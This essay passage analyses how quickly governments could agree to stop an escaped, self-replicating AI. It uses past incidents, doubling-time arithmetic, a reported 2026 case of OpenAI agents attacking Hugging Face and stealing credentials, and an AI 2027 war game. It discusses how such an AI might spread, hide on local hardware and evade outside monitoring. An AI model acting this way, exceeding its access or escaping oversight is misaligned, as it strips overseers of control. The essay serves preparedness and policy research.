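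These figures may make agreement look slower than it would be in an emergency. They mostly record when governments announced a conclusion, which can be long after they reached it or acted on it. On the day the SolarWinds breach became public, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect the affected software, without needing to know who was responsible.

These cases may also make agreement look too fast. The investigators of the three state attacks had known suspects and earlier malware to compare. They mainly had to convince allies, and the accused governments never agreed. OpenAI cooperated with its victim. The table omits attacks that nobody solved and any that nobody noticed. Only COVID-19 required many governments to take an expensive step together.

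### What a delay costs

A delay matters more when the AI is growing faster. If the computing power it controls doubles every *d* days, then after a delay of *t* days it controls 2^(*t*/*d*) times as much as before. The doubling times below are illustrative.

| Delay | Growth if power doubles every 30 days | Growth if power doubles every 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days | 1.4 times | 3.6 times |
| 30 days | 2 times | 20 times |
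| 56 days | 3.6 times | 256 times |
| 123 days | 17 times | 195,000 times |
| 233 days | 218 times | 10 billion times |

The last figure is impossible. An AI that started with one server would end up with far more servers than exist, so weekly doubling would have to stop long before then.

Several things would slow an escaped AI's spread. A large model needs powerful graphics processors, which are expensive and usually busy, so their owners would probably notice if someone else used them. An AI that rented machines would need money and an account that passed the cloud company's checks. If it broke into machines instead, it would run out of easy targets, and defenders would repair the flaws it relied on. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a model copied itself onto three machines in succession in 2 hours and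 41 minutes, but the researchers had made the machines easy to break into and given each one a large graphics processor.

An escaped AI's growth may also be visible from outside. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about how to detect uncontrolled AI systems. They think the most reliable place to look is traffic to the few cloud providers that run the most advanced models. But copies spreading across servers are hard to detect from public information alone, and would be much easier to detect if regulators could see the providers' records.

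The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how long a coalition has to respond. If the AI is on *A* machines when somebody notices it, that number doubles every *d* days, and the coalition can clear at most *B* machines, then it has *d* × log₂(*B*/*A*) days. With 100 machines at the start and a limit of 10,000, that is about 199 days if the number doubles every 30 days, and about 47 days if it doubles every 7.

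A window of 199 days would cover every delay in the first table except NotPetya's. A window of 47 days would cover the 25-day Sony investigation and the 30 days before WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency. It would not cover the 56 days between OpenAI's first warning and its announcement, or the 71 days between WHO hearing of COVID-19 and calling it a pandemic, which is when many governments finally took concerted action.

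Doubling the coalition's capacity to 20,000 machines would lengthen the window by only one doubling time. If the AI doubles every week, finishing a week earlier therefore helps as much as being able to clear twice as many machines.

### Slow, fast and hidden

Governments are most likely to agree in time if the AI grows slowly and visibly. They would have months to compare logs, send in outside investigators and argue, and new evidence would keep arriving meanwhile. The main risk is that they would wait too long, as most governments did with COVID-19 in February 2020, when they already had the information they needed. An AI that has done little harm for two months may seem tolerable, and each government could convince itself that waiting another week would add little risk.

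If the AI grows quickly and visibly, few people will doubt that it exists, but they may be convinced too late to stop it. OpenAI's response on 19 July 2026 shows how much can happen in a few hours. Its monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 Universal Time, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including, according to Axios, credentials for the monitoring tool itself. OpenAI did not need permission to stop its own agents on its own network. Governments that had to consult one another would take longer, so against a fast AI they would have to rely on triggers for action agreed beforehand and on operators with the authority to disconnect machines immediately.

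The third possibility is an AI that hides until it is strong. Agreement could hardly begin, because there would be no evidence to show anyone. The intruders at SolarWinds stayed hidden for more than a year, even with human limits such as the need for sleep.

An escaped AI becomes somewhat harder to hide as it grows, because a large operation leaves bills, network traffic and busy processors. It might therefore keep a few copies on privately owned machines and wait. Bollinger and colleagues found that agents running entirely on local hardware leave far fewer traces that outsiders can see, and warned that the opportunity to detect uncontrolled AI from outside may be closing. They also found that people check an agent's work less carefully once it has proved useful, so an AI might not have to be very good at hiding. By the time such an AI did something that convinced governments it was dangerous,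 it might be able to resist them.

### A shutdown that came too late

A scenario exercise in Washington was based on *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast of superhuman AI arriving within a few years. The players included well-known AI thinkers and current or former government officials. According to one player's account, the AI went rogue so openly that the warning could not have been clearer. The players then shut AI down internationally by unplugging the servers, but doing this properly took a few months. By then a highly capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely agreed that it would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else.

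In this game the players did agree, but they lost because carrying out the decision took too long. The player also thought that switching off every AI that might have competed with the rogue one had hurt them. Losing those other AIs is a real drawback of a total shutdown. Hugging Face used an AI model to analyse the attack on it, and investigators hunting for hidden copies would probably want one too.

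But the exercise is poor evidence of how long a real shutdown would take. It was a single game, and the only account comes from one participant. The people running or playing it supplied the figure of a few months, since nobody unplugged anything. The ending also depends on the assumption that a very powerful AI could keep running on a few computers. Someone who rejects that assumption would expect the shutdown to have worked.

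Running a game many times can show how people tend to behave under its rules, but not whether those rules are realistic. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, an exercise about possible AI futures, which facilitators ran over four years. It reports recurring patterns, such as the destabilising effect of a race to build AI. If the game's rules are unrealistic, however, all 43 games share the fault. The script of RAND's exercise, for instance, revealed the culprit after a week, whereas OpenAI needed 12 days to identify its own agents.

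Smith and colleagues use games more modestly, to find out which questions and capabilities matter in a problem that nobody understands well yet. A player who asks for a telephone line to Beijing and finds that none exists learns something useful, even if the game's attack is unrealistic.

Rehearsals can also mislead the people who hear about them. In October, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI companies were preparing for the aftermath of a major disaster. According to a summary in *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026), the companies expected it within 6 to 12 months, most likely as a cyberattack on banking, the internet, power or water. Lawson objects that journalists treat such scenarios as evidence of the threat, and that American debates about cybersecurity have followed the same pattern for thirty years. The objection is fair, because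 a rehearsal shows that executives take a disaster seriously, or want others to, but is little evidence of how likely the disaster is.

### The optimistic reply

An optimist could argue that past delays are a poor guide, because an AI that was shutting down hospitals would get people to focus on the threat much faster than stolen emails did, and investigators can now use AI themselves. The July attack supports some of this argument.

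AI made the technical work much faster. Hugging Face analysed its logs in hours instead of days and ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. But Hugging Face did not learn whose agents had attacked it until about ten days after the break-in. Reading its own logs faster would not have helped much, because OpenAI had the decisive records.

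Hugging Face did have one good clue, which was that a highly skilled intruder had gone after files from a hacking test. Less than three weeks earlier, Bollinger and colleagues had listed great skill applied to a trivial goal among the most useful signs of an uncontrolled AI. An investigator who had been told to look for this mismatch might at least have asked AI companies whether they were missing any agents.

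AI did not make the outside investigation quick either. METR's AI agents did most of the reading, but the report came out four weeks after OpenAI and the investigators agreed on terms. People still had to visit the company, ask for missing data, check the agents' work and negotiate what to publish.

The July attack is weak evidence on whether visible harm speeds up agreement, since it did little harm that the public could see. NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage within days, and the joint accusation still took 233 days. COVID-19 is stronger evidence that visible harm helps, because many governments acted once their own hospitals began to fill. But by then the virus had spread well beyond the patients they could count. UN News' *Independent panel finds critical early failings in COVID-19 response* (2021) quotes the panel's warning that "viruses move in minutes and hours, rather than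 in days and weeks."

Harm from an AI could lag behind its spread in the same way. If the AI doubles every week and the harm becomes visible two weeks after each machine is infected, governments will see harm from only a quarter of the infected machines. Visible harm may also lead a frightened government to blame a rival, which could make agreement impossible.

The optimist is probably right that a victim could analyse and stop an attack within days, but obtaining another organisation's records and getting governments to act on them would still depend mostly on people.

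### Where preparation would save the most time

The slow stages of the OpenAI and COVID-19 cases can be put end to end to make a rough calendar for an unprepared world.

| Stage | Based on | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the first warning | OpenAI, 26 May to the alert of 19 July | 54 |
| Identifying the AI and announcing it | OpenAI, 19 to 21 July | 2 |
| Having outsiders check the evidence | METR, 21 July to 26 August | 36 |
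| Acting on an official alarm | COVID-19, 30 January to 11 March | 41 |
| Total | | 133 |

In 133 days, an AI that doubled every month would grow about 22-fold, and one that doubled every week would grow more than 500,000-fold. If preparation cut the four stages to 3, 2, 7 and 3 days, the total would be 15 days, and the AI would grow 1.4-fold at the monthly rate or 4.4-fold at the weekly rate. These shorter times are invented, but they show where time could be saved, and perfecting the forensic work, which took two days, would save almost none.

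Understanding the first warning sooner would save the most time. OpenAI is now listing behaviours that staff must escalate, and deciding in advance who may pause a test, isolate a system or notify outsiders. The list includes unauthorised coordination between agents, which staff saw in May and again on 27 June. With these rules, staff might have caught the problem weeks earlier, though it is easier to write a rule for an incident after it has happened. The rules would also be far less burdensome than anything governments might have to do later.

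Identification took only two days because agents happened to set off an alert at OpenAI. Without that alert, it could have become the longest stage. A victim could shorten this stage by sending its clues to every large developer at once, through contacts arranged beforehand. OpenAI and Hugging Face were already in touch on 17 July, three days before they matched their evidence. If Hugging Face had already found the name of OpenAI's server in its logs and mentioned it, the two companies might have made the match that day.

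Prompt reporting and well-kept records help too. The FBI credited Sony with reporting the 2014 attack within hours, which helped investigators identify the source. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) found that American agencies had been slow to share information with one another, and that some had not preserved enough data to investigate properly. Rival governments would presumably share information even more slowly.

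OpenAI and its outside investigators agreed on terms on 29 July, eight days after the company's announcement. If developers and investigators agreed on terms before an incident, they could remove most of that delay and the investigation could start sooner. A short preliminary finding on whether the logs were genuine would also give governments something to act on while the full investigation continued.

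Triggers agreed in advance would shorten the last stage the most, provided they required governments to take a first step. Governments would also need a way to talk to each other. Players in all four runs of RAND's exercise wanted a back channel to China that both sides already knew how to use, because setting one up during the crisis would take too long. In one run, players pointed out that the AI might have compromised ordinary telecommunications. A government might then be unable to trust a call that seemed to come from Beijing, so the two sides would need equipment that did not depend on the public network, and would have to test it regularly.

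These measures would help little against an AI that hides, because each begins after somebody has noticed something. Finding hidden systems would require searching for them before there was any alarm. Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring organisation that does not depend on AI companies for its money. They think it could start now with philanthropic funding and public information, while seeking access to the cloud providers' records.
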